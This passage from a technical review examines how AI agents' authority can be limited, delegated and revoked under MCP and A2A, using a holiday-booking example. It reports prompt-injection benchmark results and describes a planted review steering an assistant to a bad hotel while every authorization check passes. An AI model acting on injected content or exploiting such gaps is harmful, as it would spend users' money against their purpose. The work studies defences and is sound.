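A2A would need the consent field, the lifetime limit and a new task state that pauses work until the user agrees. Louck and colleagues published sample code for that state. Version 1.0 of A2A already includes a pause for authorization, which serves much of the same purpose.

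The current text of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could support part of this. It lets a server determine the scopes for a call from that call's arguments, so a bank's server could require a scope for paying exactly $1,000 to Hotel X. But because clients accumulate scopes, the assistant's token would still permit the hotel payment when the assistant later pays for the taxi, and only the bank's own records would prevent a second hotel payment.

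### Authority tied to one task

AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent has for every task, from authority that exists only for one task. Its software already enforces standing authority. An administrator lists the tools an agent may call and marks some of them as needing approval. The software checks this list at every call, so a change can take effect on the next call instead of at the next token renewal.

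AGNTCY has published a sketch of a signed object that ties an agent's authority to a task. A credential issuer would return the object after the user's approval. In AGNTCY's example, it permits an agent to restart a payment service. In the hotel example, it would identify the user, the assistant, the booking agent and the A2A task, and include an expiry time and a fingerprint of the booking agent's key. It would permit only payment, on one server and for one hotel. The bank could check all of this without asking either agent what it was trying to do.

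AGNTCY lists three pieces still to be built. The first is the authorization object, with rules for validating it. The second connects AGNTCY's approval software to A2A's pause for authorization, so that a request from the booking agent reaches the user through the assistant. The third is an A2A extension that lets a caller declare which operation it wants.

The declaration would supply the skill name that A2A requests lack. The assistant could declare that the work involves paying Hotel X, and the booking agent could refuse anything beyond that before calling a tool. AGNTCY requires that a declaration only narrow the caller's existing permissions. Otherwise, any agent could gain permissions by declaring them.

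*Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2025) proposes a simpler way to tie a token to a task. A transaction token is a signed token that lasts minutes and carries details of one request through a chain of services. Liu and Ni would put the A2A task number in its "purpose" field and the user's message in a part that no service may change. The token's scope could not exceed that of the user's original token.

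This design works only among services that already trust a common issuer. The airline, hotel, taxi firm and bank in the holiday example usually don't have one. Any service that reads the token could also read the user's message, so the taxi firm might learn why the user is travelling. The draft expired in April 2026. Neither it nor AGNTCY's sketch includes measurements of attacks prevented or tasks completed.

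### Tokens that can only shrink

When the assistant hands work to the booking agent, it must also hand over some authority. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) designed tokens that agents can pass on but whose permissions they cannot expand. Their software sits between an agent and its MCP tools and issues a signed capability token for each call its policy allows. In their sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

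Let a be the token's action, r its resource, b its budget in calls, e its expiry time and d the number of times agents may still pass it on. A token derived from it, with values marked by primes, is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose the assistant has a token for three payments from the user's travel account:

| Token | Calls | Expires | Further handovers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
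| Assistant's token | 3 | 12:05 | 2 | Issued under the policy |
| Assistant to booking agent | 2 | 12:03 | 1 | Valid |
| Booking agent to payment agent | 1 | 12:02 | 0 | Valid |
| Booking agent to payment agent, with more time | 1 | 12:04 | 0 | Invalid, because the booking agent's own token expires at 12:03 |
| Payment agent to anyone else | 1 | 12:02 | None left | Invalid |

Under the rule, each token is no larger than the one before it, so the last is no larger than the first, and a token with a depth of two can pass through at most two handovers. This main guarantee holds whatever the models do, as long as they cannot forge signatures or bypass the gateway that checks the tokens.

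The guarantee is too narrow for the holiday example. The budget limits the number of calls but not the amount spent, so three permitted payments could be $50 or $5,000 each. A new token must also keep its parent's action and resource, so the assistant cannot narrow a token for the travel account to one for Hotel X alone. The rule compares each token only with its parent, so the assistant could give two agents a budget of three calls each. Preventing six payments would require a shared count at the gateway.

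Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the whole system on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

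Without an attack, AgentCap reduced the share of tasks completed by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, and none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

These results provide little evidence about the shrinking rule, because the benchmarks mostly test one agent at a time. The reductions come from the policy checks as a whole, including one that refuses a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. The evidence on handovers comes from smaller controlled scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session.

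Refusals can also disrupt legitimate work. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after a refused call. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so one refusal would lower the starting score to 0.56 and block further payments. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. A hostile hotel listing that provoked one refused call could stop the booking. In a test of 23 configurations, however, the legitimate request in each trial still went through.

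Within one company, AgentCap needs no change to MCP, because a wrapper requests the tokens and a gateway checks them. The holiday example involves more than one company, so A2A would need a common token format and a way for the bank to decide whose signatures to accept. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work.

### Binding a token to a key and recording who acts

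A thief who steals a five-minute payment token can still use it for up to five minutes. A sender-constrained token removes most of that opportunity because a copy is useless without the holder's private key. The IETF's September 2023 standard, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, defines one way to bind both access and refresh tokens to such a key.

The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server binds the access token to the public key. With each request, the client sends the token and a new signed statement of the request's method and address. The client signs this statement with the private key, and the receiving server checks that the signature matches the key bound to the token. Someone who steals the token from a log can't use it, because they don't have the private key needed to sign the statement.

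Key binding would break the holiday booking as Louck and colleagues describe it, because the booking agent can't use a payment token that the bank has bound to the assistant's key. Giving the booking agent the assistant's private key would defeat the purpose of binding the token. Either the bank has to bind the token to the booking agent's key from the start, as in AGNTCY's sketch, or the booking agent needs its own new token.

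Token exchange, another OAuth standard, can supply that new token. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026) describe their company's use of it in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*. An agent first gets a token for the user, then trades it at the company's login service for one that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. Each further agent in a chain adds another layer to the actor field. In the holiday example, the bank would see that the booking agent was acting for the assistant and the assistant for the user. This addresses the loss of identity along delegation chains.

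A token exchange service must check that the first token is meant for the agent's application, not for the gateway where the new token will work. Kumar and colleagues say the most common misconfiguration is checking for the gateway instead.

MCP's list of ten standards includes neither DPoP nor token exchange, and its current text requires clients to send tokens in the bearer format. To support DPoP, MCP would have to permit a second format, let servers advertise support for it, and specify how clients produce the signatures. A draft submitted to the IETF in 2026 would extend key binding to connections that do not use HTTP, including MCP's.

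Both mechanisms are established standards. Kumar and colleagues report using token exchange in production but give no figures for thefts or misuse prevented. Key binding does not protect against prompt injection, because a misled booking agent still has its key and will sign the harmful request.

### Access through an employer

If the same trip is for work, the employer can decide which services the assistant may reach. MCP's enterprise-managed authorization extension, which became stable in June 2026, lets the employer do this through its identity provider, the service employees already use to log in at work.

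According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, the employee signs in to the assistant once. The assistant then asks the identity provider for a signed statement addressed to the travel server's authorization server. The identity provider checks the employee's groups and role against the administrator's policy before issuing the statement. The assistant exchanges the statement for an access token, and the employee never sees a consent page for the travel server.

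A service such as the travel company still controls access tokens through its own authorization server, according to Atlassian, whose servers support the extension. In its statement, the employer identifies the employee and confirms that it permits the connection. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that the identity provider can map scopes, so an employer could allow junior staff to search for flights but not to buy them.

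This is the most widely adopted of the protocol changes. At launch, Okta supported it as an identity provider, Anthropic and Microsoft supported it in their clients, and seven companies supported it on their servers. The original Model Context Protocol proposal gave a working end-to-end implementation as its test evidence, which shows that the exchange works but not that it reduces excess permissions or successful attacks.

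The extension controls which servers an assistant can connect to more than what it does there. InfoQ (2026) reports that one writer argues companies still need a separate policy check for sensitive operations. For example, an identity provider may let an employee's assistant use the travel server, but it does not decide whether the assistant may pay $1,000 to Hotel X.

Kumar and colleagues handle more of the access control in a gateway in front of dozens of their company's MCP servers. Previously, some servers had no login, others used one key shared by all callers, and a few used OAuth. The gateway now logs callers in and attaches the right credential for each server. The servers only verify the tokens, using shared code.

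The most important check is whether an employee may use a shared account. Suppose the travel server buys tickets through one company account. The gateway identifies the employee making the request and confirms that they may use the account before attaching its credential. Without this check, anyone who could reach the server could spend the company's money, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. The log then records both the employee and the account.

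The gateway keeps most tokens off employees' machines and gives the client a session handle instead. Someone who breaks into the gateway may therefore reach every service behind it. Automated programs also log in by sending a password for their own account, a method that OAuth 2.1 omits. The paper is an experience report and gives no counts of attacks, wrongly refused calls or outages.

### How often to ask the user

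Narrower permissions usually mean more requests for approval, and people who see many requests may stop reading them. Louck and colleagues call this consent fatigue and propose approving related payments together. In the revised booking, the user answers three prompts: one for the calendar, one for all the payments and one from the bank. Approving each payment separately, with a bank check each time, would take seven prompts. No users tried either version. A single approval is less tedious, but an unwanted $50 taxi is also easier to miss in a list that totals $1,550.

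Enterprise-managed authorization removes the consent prompt for each server. This suits an employer that owns the data and has staff to set the rules. The extension's Model Context Protocol overview calls individual consent ideal for consumer applications, where people decide what may access their data.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, reserve human attention for changes. An agent can read data within its permissions, but a request to change something creates a draft for a person to approve. An operator can allow automatic execution for some tools until a set time. For risky actions, the server can first calculate the likely effect and return a hash:

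h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

Here t is the tool, x the details of the request, I the server's calculation of the effect, C a fixed format for recording these and H a hash function. If the user approves $1,000 for Hotel X and the agent then submits a different payee, the hash of the request no longer matches the approved one and the server refuses it. With an optional check, the server also refuses if the situation has changed since approval, for example because the hotel has sold the room.

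At version 0.1.0, OpenPort's reference program passed 20 unit tests, and 80 malformed requests caused no server errors. The tests covered drafts and approvals, but Zhu and colleagues had not yet written dedicated tests for the rule that stops a repeated request from paying twice or for the check that detects a changed situation. The program uses ordinary bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one could submit drafts. Its protection also depends on the operator labelling tools correctly and the reviewer reading the drafts.

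### Who does the extra work

A ten-room hotel that runs its own booking server has nobody to write policies or manage keys. Processing time is a minor concern, since every check that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds. Most of the work is describing each tool's action, resource, permitted purposes and sensitive inputs.

Even specialists make mistakes in these descriptions. A tool that checks AgentCap policies for conflicts found two contradictory rules in an eight-permission customer-service policy, which made one permission impossible to obtain. The banking policy had a similar problem. Having a model write the rules takes less human effort but can block more legitimate work. On AgentDojo without attacks, GPT-4o completed 68.0% of tasks under Progent's model-generated rules and 78.4% under AgentCap's handwritten policies.

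A gateway can do this work for a company's own servers. In the design by Kumar and colleagues, a server team registers its server and adds the shared verification code. The independent hotel has no gateway, so its best option is probably a hosted authorization service or a software kit with safe defaults.

AGNTCY's plan makes extensions optional, so small operators can delay adopting them. A booking agent that does not recognize a declared operation ignores it and works as before. This avoids broken connections, but the assistant can't rely on the limit unless it first confirms that the booking agent supports the extension.

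### A valid payment to the wrong hotel

The hardest objection is that a valid, narrow token does not show that the agent chose the action for the user's purpose. Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and separated two questions that a server should answer at the time of a call: who passed authority to whom, and where the information behind the action came from and whether that source was entitled to cause it. Tokens mainly help the server answer the first.

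Stating a purpose in the token does not solve this. In AgentCap, the model declares its own intent for each call, which confines the token to a purpose on the policy's list. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat that declaration as proof of good behaviour. AGNTCY likewise says that the user's objective helps the person approving a request but is free-form text that no server can check a call against.

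AgentCap goes further by checking where the payee came from, but this check can also block the legitimate payment in the holiday example. The user asked for a trip without naming a hotel, so Hotel X's payment details come only from a listing, which the policy may treat as untrusted. The payment can go ahead if the user approves Hotel X by name and the software records that approval as trusted information.

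Suppose a planted review leads the assistant to recommend Hotel Z, a poor hotel that also costs $1,000. The user knows neither hotel and approves. The bank issues a five-minute token for that amount and payee, binds it to the booking agent's key and records both agents. Every check passes because the attacker influenced the choice before the bank issued the token. The narrow token still limits the loss to one payment of $1,000, whereas the token in the original booking would have remained usable for other purchases for hours or days.

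## Proposals for expiry and revocation

If a user realizes at 12:10 that the assistant has chosen the wrong hotel, cancelling the assistant's token may not stop the booking. The assistant may already have obtained another token for the booking agent, the booking agent may have scheduled a payment for the evening, and the hotel may hold a reservation that it will charge for without checking any token again.

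*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller cancels a task, revokes the token that started it and sees the local process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from that task, so a remote worker can still turn a reservation into a purchase. In both MCP's Tasks extension and A2A, cancellation is only a request, and work already under way may still finish.

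### Four ways to end access

The basic methods fail in different ways when part of the network is down:

| Method | Delay after revocation | Network cost | If a service is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry with renewal | Up to the token's remaining lifetime | One renewal per token per lifetime | Agents that can't reach the issuer lose access as their tokens expire |
| Asking the issuer on each use | One network exchange, or longer if the service caches answers | One query per call | The service must refuse valid calls or risk accepting revoked tokens |
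| Checking every parent in a delegation chain | One exchange per link | One query per link, per call | One unreachable issuer in the chain forces the same choice |
| Sending a notice to every service | However long the notice takes to arrive | One message per service, plus retries | A service that misses the notice accepts the token until it expires |

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, weigh these methods for tokens that agents can pass on only in narrower form. If a service validates such a token entirely offline, revocation is extremely hard or impossible. They consider a network check acceptable in most cases, since agents usually have network access anyway. To avoid depending on a central service, they suggest tokens that expire after five minutes, checking the parent chain, or a cryptographic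 accumulator, which is a compact published value that represents all valid tokens. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the set. The accumulator's cryptography is complex to manage. They tested none of the options.

In the holiday example, the user can make an "emergency stop" by revoking the coordinating agent's token. The flight and hotel services then find the revoked parent token when they check the chain. A service that skips this check and validates only the flight agent's own five-minute token could keep accepting it for up to five minutes.

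Revocation is also routine in this design, because the coordinator replaces its sub-agents' tokens whenever the user changes the plan. Suppose the flight agent has a token that lets it hold tickets worth up to $1,500, and the coordinator replaces it with one for $1,200. Until the old token stops working, the agent could use both to hold tickets worth $2,700.

The number of calls an agent can make after its access is revoked depends as much on its speed as on the delay before revocation takes effect. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulated an agent that makes 100 calls per time step and counted the calls that succeeded after revocation. Expiry after 60 steps allowed 6,000 calls, periodic checks with the issuer allowed 2,400, and a revocation notice that took five steps to arrive allowed 500. A token limited to 50 uses allowed 50 calls, regardless of the agent's speed.

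The comparison leaves out the extra renewals that the use limit requires. At 100 calls per step, an agent limited to 50 calls per token needs 120 renewals in the time that one 60-step token would last. The limit therefore reduces unauthorized calls by a factor of 120 but increases renewals by the same factor. It also applies to each token separately, so ten tokens could allow 500 calls, and a slow agent might take hours to use up its 50 calls.

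*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to use short expiry without contacting an issuer. A parent agent signs a short "heartbeat" message every 10 seconds, and each sub-agent must present a recent one with its own credential. The service checks the heartbeat using a stored public key and its own clock. If the operator shuts down the parent, its sub-agents lose access within about 40 seconds. Shutting down the top of a 49-agent hierarchy stopped every level within the predicted time.

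The 90-fold improvement over OAuth that Deochake reports is relative to a one-hour token that no service checks with its issuer. Introspection with a 30-second cache, as in the earlier 12:10 example, takes about as long as the heartbeats. The main advantage of heartbeats is that they still work when the issuer is unreachable, but sub-agents also lose access when a network fault cuts them off from a healthy parent. Heartbeats don't help against a thief who has the parent's signing key, since the thief can produce new heartbeats until the services receive a notice to reject that key.

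*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared simplified models of ten mechanisms on 1,000 simulated gateways. When updates were withheld from 20% of the gateways, revocation notices with retries reached only the other 80%. Checking for revocation on each use, and refusing access whenever the check failed, reduced legitimate availability by 20% and took 600 messages per gateway.

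Two approaches met all of the researchers' requirements. Gateways that regularly read a signed log of revocations used 6.0 messages each, but accepted an average of 50.5 calls after revocation. Combining notices with a separate repair route reduced that average to 0.9 calls, but used 8.0 messages. When updates were withheld from half the gateways, the repair route needed 9.5 messages, which exceeded the researchers' limit of 8.1. The choice should therefore depend on how much harm a late call can do, since fifty late payments would matter far more than fifty late flight searches.

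### One command for all of a user's tokens

A user or employer may not know which tokens an agent has obtained. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes an endpoint that takes a user's name instead of a token. A security tool or the employer's identity provider sends the request, for example when someone leaves the company. The authorization server MUST revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new login before it issues more tokens. It SHOULD also invalidate access tokens, but may report success without doing so.

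Despite its name, the draft defines a command to a single authorization server, so an employer would have to send it separately to the travel company, the calendar company and any others. The command also may not close the 50-minute gap in the earlier 12:10 example.

The success response, HTTP status 204, means only that revocation has begun. A server MAY later send a completion notice through the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for exchanging security events between companies. The framework can also carry a "session revoked" event in the other direction, from the identity provider to the authorization server, which may ignore it. Parecki presents the new request, by contrast, as a command with defined results.

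The command is poorly suited to stopping one misbehaving assistant because it logs the user out everywhere, including from any other assistants that depend on the same server. An attacker who could send such requests could lock out a whole company. The draft expired in August 2026 and, according to its IETF status page, has no formal standing there.

### Revoking everything that grew from one grant

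Zhu and Wang start from the grant instead of the user or the token. The original grant is the root, and each version of it has a number called an epoch. Revocation retires the current epoch in a recorded event called the cut. A carrier is anything that can keep, pass on or use authority from the grant, such as a token, task, timer, queued message or reservation. A fence is a check that a service applies at the last point where it can still refuse an action.

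They call the goal root-scoped authorization quiescence. Let c be the cut, b the fence at a service and k an action that the service accepted under the old grant. If k was still unfinished at the cut, or came after it, quiescence requires that

k comes before b, and the service has a signed receipt for k

The service must also have learned of c before it installed b. Every listed service has to meet these conditions, and every carrier must have ended, lost its ability to act, or moved to another valid grant. The protocol has six steps:

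1. A ledger records the cut, after which the issuer refuses to create or widen any authority under the old grant. The same record fixes the list of services to cover and the messages in transit between them.
2. The software identifies every carrier whose authority currently depends on the old grant.
3. Each service installs its fence and refuses later actions under the old grant. It then issues receipts for the actions it accepted earlier.
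4. The services match each message that one sent with exactly one outcome at its destination: accepted, refused or expired.
5. Each service signs a report on its carriers, fence, receipts and messages.
6. A verifier combines the reports and issues a certificate only if they are complete and consistent.

Step 4 must count messages because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is still in transit between them.

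The verifier returns "not quiescent" if it finds authority that still works, "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, and "quiescent" otherwise. A timeout never changes either of the first two results to "quiescent".

An agent may also work under several grants. If a colleague has separately authorized the same booking agent, ending the user's grant should not stop the colleague's trip. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) addresses this problem by revoking individual links between agents, whereas OAuth and MCP revoke tokens or scopes. Zhu and Wang let work continue only if another current grant is sufficient on its own, and the service must reauthorize the work under that grant without widening it. If the work needed both people's approval, withdrawing either approval stops it.

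### One grant, two tokens and a queued payment

Suppose the user's grant has produced two tokens and one scheduled job:

| Time | Event | Treatment under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The user approves the trip | Epoch 1 of the grant begins |
| 12:02 | The assistant obtains one token for a hotel agent and one for a flight agent | Both tokens are carriers |
| 12:05 | The hotel agent queues a $1,000 payment to Hotel Z for 18:00 | The job is a third carrier |
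| 12:10:00 | The user withdraws the grant | The cut retires epoch 1 and stops new tokens |
| 12:10:02 | The flight agent buys a $500 ticket | The airline accepts, because its fence is not yet in place |
| 12:10:04 | The airline, hotel and bank install fences | Both tokens stop working, and the airline issues a receipt for the ticket |
| 12:10:06 | The queue confirms that it has deleted the job | The verifier can issue the certificate once all reports arrive |

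If the user had revoked only the two tokens, the bank might still have paid Hotel Z at 18:00, because the queued job no longer needed either token. Under the protocol, the bank's fence would block that payment even if the queue failed to delete the job, because the payment relies on epoch 1.

If the queue never replies, the verdict stays indeterminate, even at midnight. The bank's fence may well have stopped the payment, but the verifier can't rule out that the queue passed the job elsewhere. If the queue reports that the job can still run, the verdict is "not quiescent".

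The design deliberately allows the ticket to be bought two seconds after the revocation. Separate companies can't all learn of a revocation at the same moment, so the protocol allows this interval and requires a receipt for everything accepted during it. The user still owes $500, but knows about the charge from the receipt.

### What the proof assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, the verifier never issues a false certificate. They need two more to show that it eventually issues a certificate. The most demanding assumptions are that the list of services is complete, that every protected action passes through a fence, and that every carrier records which grant it depends on. The services must also report honestly and keep their records through a crash.

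Under these assumptions, the issuer can't create new authority after the cut, and the records identify all the old authority. Messages in transit must end up somewhere on the list, and a fence blocks any remaining carrier that tries to act.

They also prove that no verifier can always tell whether work has ended when a service is uncooperative. The service may hold a delayed job that can still act, and from outside this can look identical to a case in which the work has ended. Because the evidence is the same in both cases, a verifier that declares success will be wrong in the first, while one that never declares success will fail to recognize the second.

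The tests covered 17 cases on a local program with a separate worker process. In both cases with only a cancellation, a late action went through after the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. A late action also went through in the one case with a cut but no fence. The fence blocked the late action in all four cases that tested it, including after a restart. A separately written checker produced the same result in all 17 cases and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to conceal a violation.

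These results show that the fence, not the cancellation, stopped the action. The tests contacted no outside service, so they do not show that an airline or bank could supply the required reports. A single company that runs all the services could plausibly meet the assumptions. For a holiday booking, the user would need a complete list of services from several companies, some of which the assistant found only that morning.

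### When a gateway can report that revocation is finished

Liu and colleagues ask a narrower question: what evidence shows that a revocation took effect at a known group of gateways? They divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
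| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No prohibited action has taken effect at any gateway during a set period |

For a delegated permission d, a set of gateways G and an observation period W, revocation is complete only if

C0(d) and, for every gateway g in G, C4(g, d) and C5(g, d, W)

A gateway's receipt must identify the gateway, the permission, the revocation event, the channel and the time the refusal took effect. C5 requires evidence from the tool itself, such as a list of files or database rows, because a malfunctioning gateway may also report incorrectly.

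C3 is not enough because a program that checks only C0 to C3 can't tell success from failure. A receiver can store the same notice in two runs that end differently. In the first, all its gateways install the refusal. In the second, the connection to one gateway fails and a later call succeeds. The program must give the same answer for both runs.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that applies the full definition. Before observation starts, it fixes the gateways, the expected calls and the deadline. It then collects the receipts, the decision on each call and the independent record of effects. It reports completion only after the deadline, and only if every item is present and no call was allowed. A late receipt can't erase a violation already recorded.

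In the main experiment, two receivers each passed notices to four gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways after it had stored the notice, and then repeated the test on other software and with live agents:

| Test | Calls allowed when notices reached every gateway | Calls allowed when some did not |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cloud machines, each of 30 rounds | 0 of 225 | 112 of 225, all of which took effect |
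| Different policy software on one machine | 0 of 225 | 112 of 225, all of which took effect |
| Live MCP workflow with two actions | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2, which took effect |
| Agent that chose its own MCP calls | 0 of 31 | 344 of 344, of which 145 changed files or data |

A second set of 16 machines gave exactly the same result. The failure rate of 49.8% does not measure how often such faults occur, because the researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the disconnected gateways. The experiment shows that half the gateways can still accept a revoked permission after the sender has received an acknowledgement and the receiver has stored the notice.

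Unlike replayed calls, the agent in the last row could react to refusals, and it made far fewer calls after being refused. However, only 4 of its 60 runs completed the assigned task, so the number of changes is a poor guide to what a competent agent would do.

Across eight test cases, treating a stored notice as completion produced seven false reports of success. Waiting for every gateway's receipt produced five, and applying the full definition produced none. The researchers designed the cases around their own definition, so the result is a check of consistency with that definition, not an error rate for real systems.

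The full definition is also awkward to apply outside a test. It needs a list of expected calls, but an operator can't know in advance what a revoked agent will attempt. In the run with the free-choosing agent, the researchers built that list from the calls the agent had actually made. An operator could send harmless test calls instead, but these would show only that the gateways refuse those particular calls.

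Each design partly fills a gap in the other. Liu and colleagues check for real effects but don't search for derived tokens or queued jobs. Zhu and Wang account for those but rely on each service's signed report. Independently checking the bank's payments could catch a fence that the bank had reported as installed but had misconfigured.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking access can't recall an email that someone has read or delete data that a service has copied. Reversing a completed payment requires a refund, which is a new action and needs its own permission. An assistant that has lost its access therefore can't cancel a $500 ticket it bought. A careful design would let the user issue a new grant that covers only cancellations and refunds.

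A disconnected gateway can't learn that a token has been revoked. It can stop accepting tokens after a set time without contact, which limits the damage but interrupts legitimate work. Every scheme also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Heartbeats, for example, continue even when a prompt injection is misleading the parent agent.

### What MCP and A2A would need

To support Zhu and Wang's design, both protocols would need a standard identifier for the original grant and its epoch. Every derived token, task and queued job would have to carry it, including the separate token that an MCP server uses with the company behind it. The link to the user's grant is easiest to lose in that separate token.

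MCP and A2A would also need a message that revokes a grant and a signed reply that distinguishes "received", "enforced at these services" and "unknown". Liu and colleagues' experiments show how misleading "received" can be on its own. MCP's Tasks extension would have to report the further work that a task has started, and A2A would have to do the same for tasks that an agent has passed on. Servers would have to check the grant again when an action takes effect, and close any open streams that depend on a revoked grant.

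Some of these changes could come much sooner. MCP could require authorization servers to offer the existing revocation endpoint and an assistant's "disconnect" button to use it. Zhu and colleagues' OpenPort already requires revocation to take effect immediately on all of a gateway's endpoints, and requires a stable reason code in the log for each resulting refusal. If MCP returned such a code to the client, an assistant could tell a revoked token from an expired one and avoid trying to renew the revoked one. Immediate revocation is realistic for one gateway with a central record, but not across several companies.

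Reporting delegated work is harder under A2A, which lets a remote agent keep its internal workings private. A booking agent, for example, may not want to reveal which suppliers it uses. It could instead sign a statement that it has closed everything under the grant, but the user would have to trust the agent whose access they had just withdrawn.
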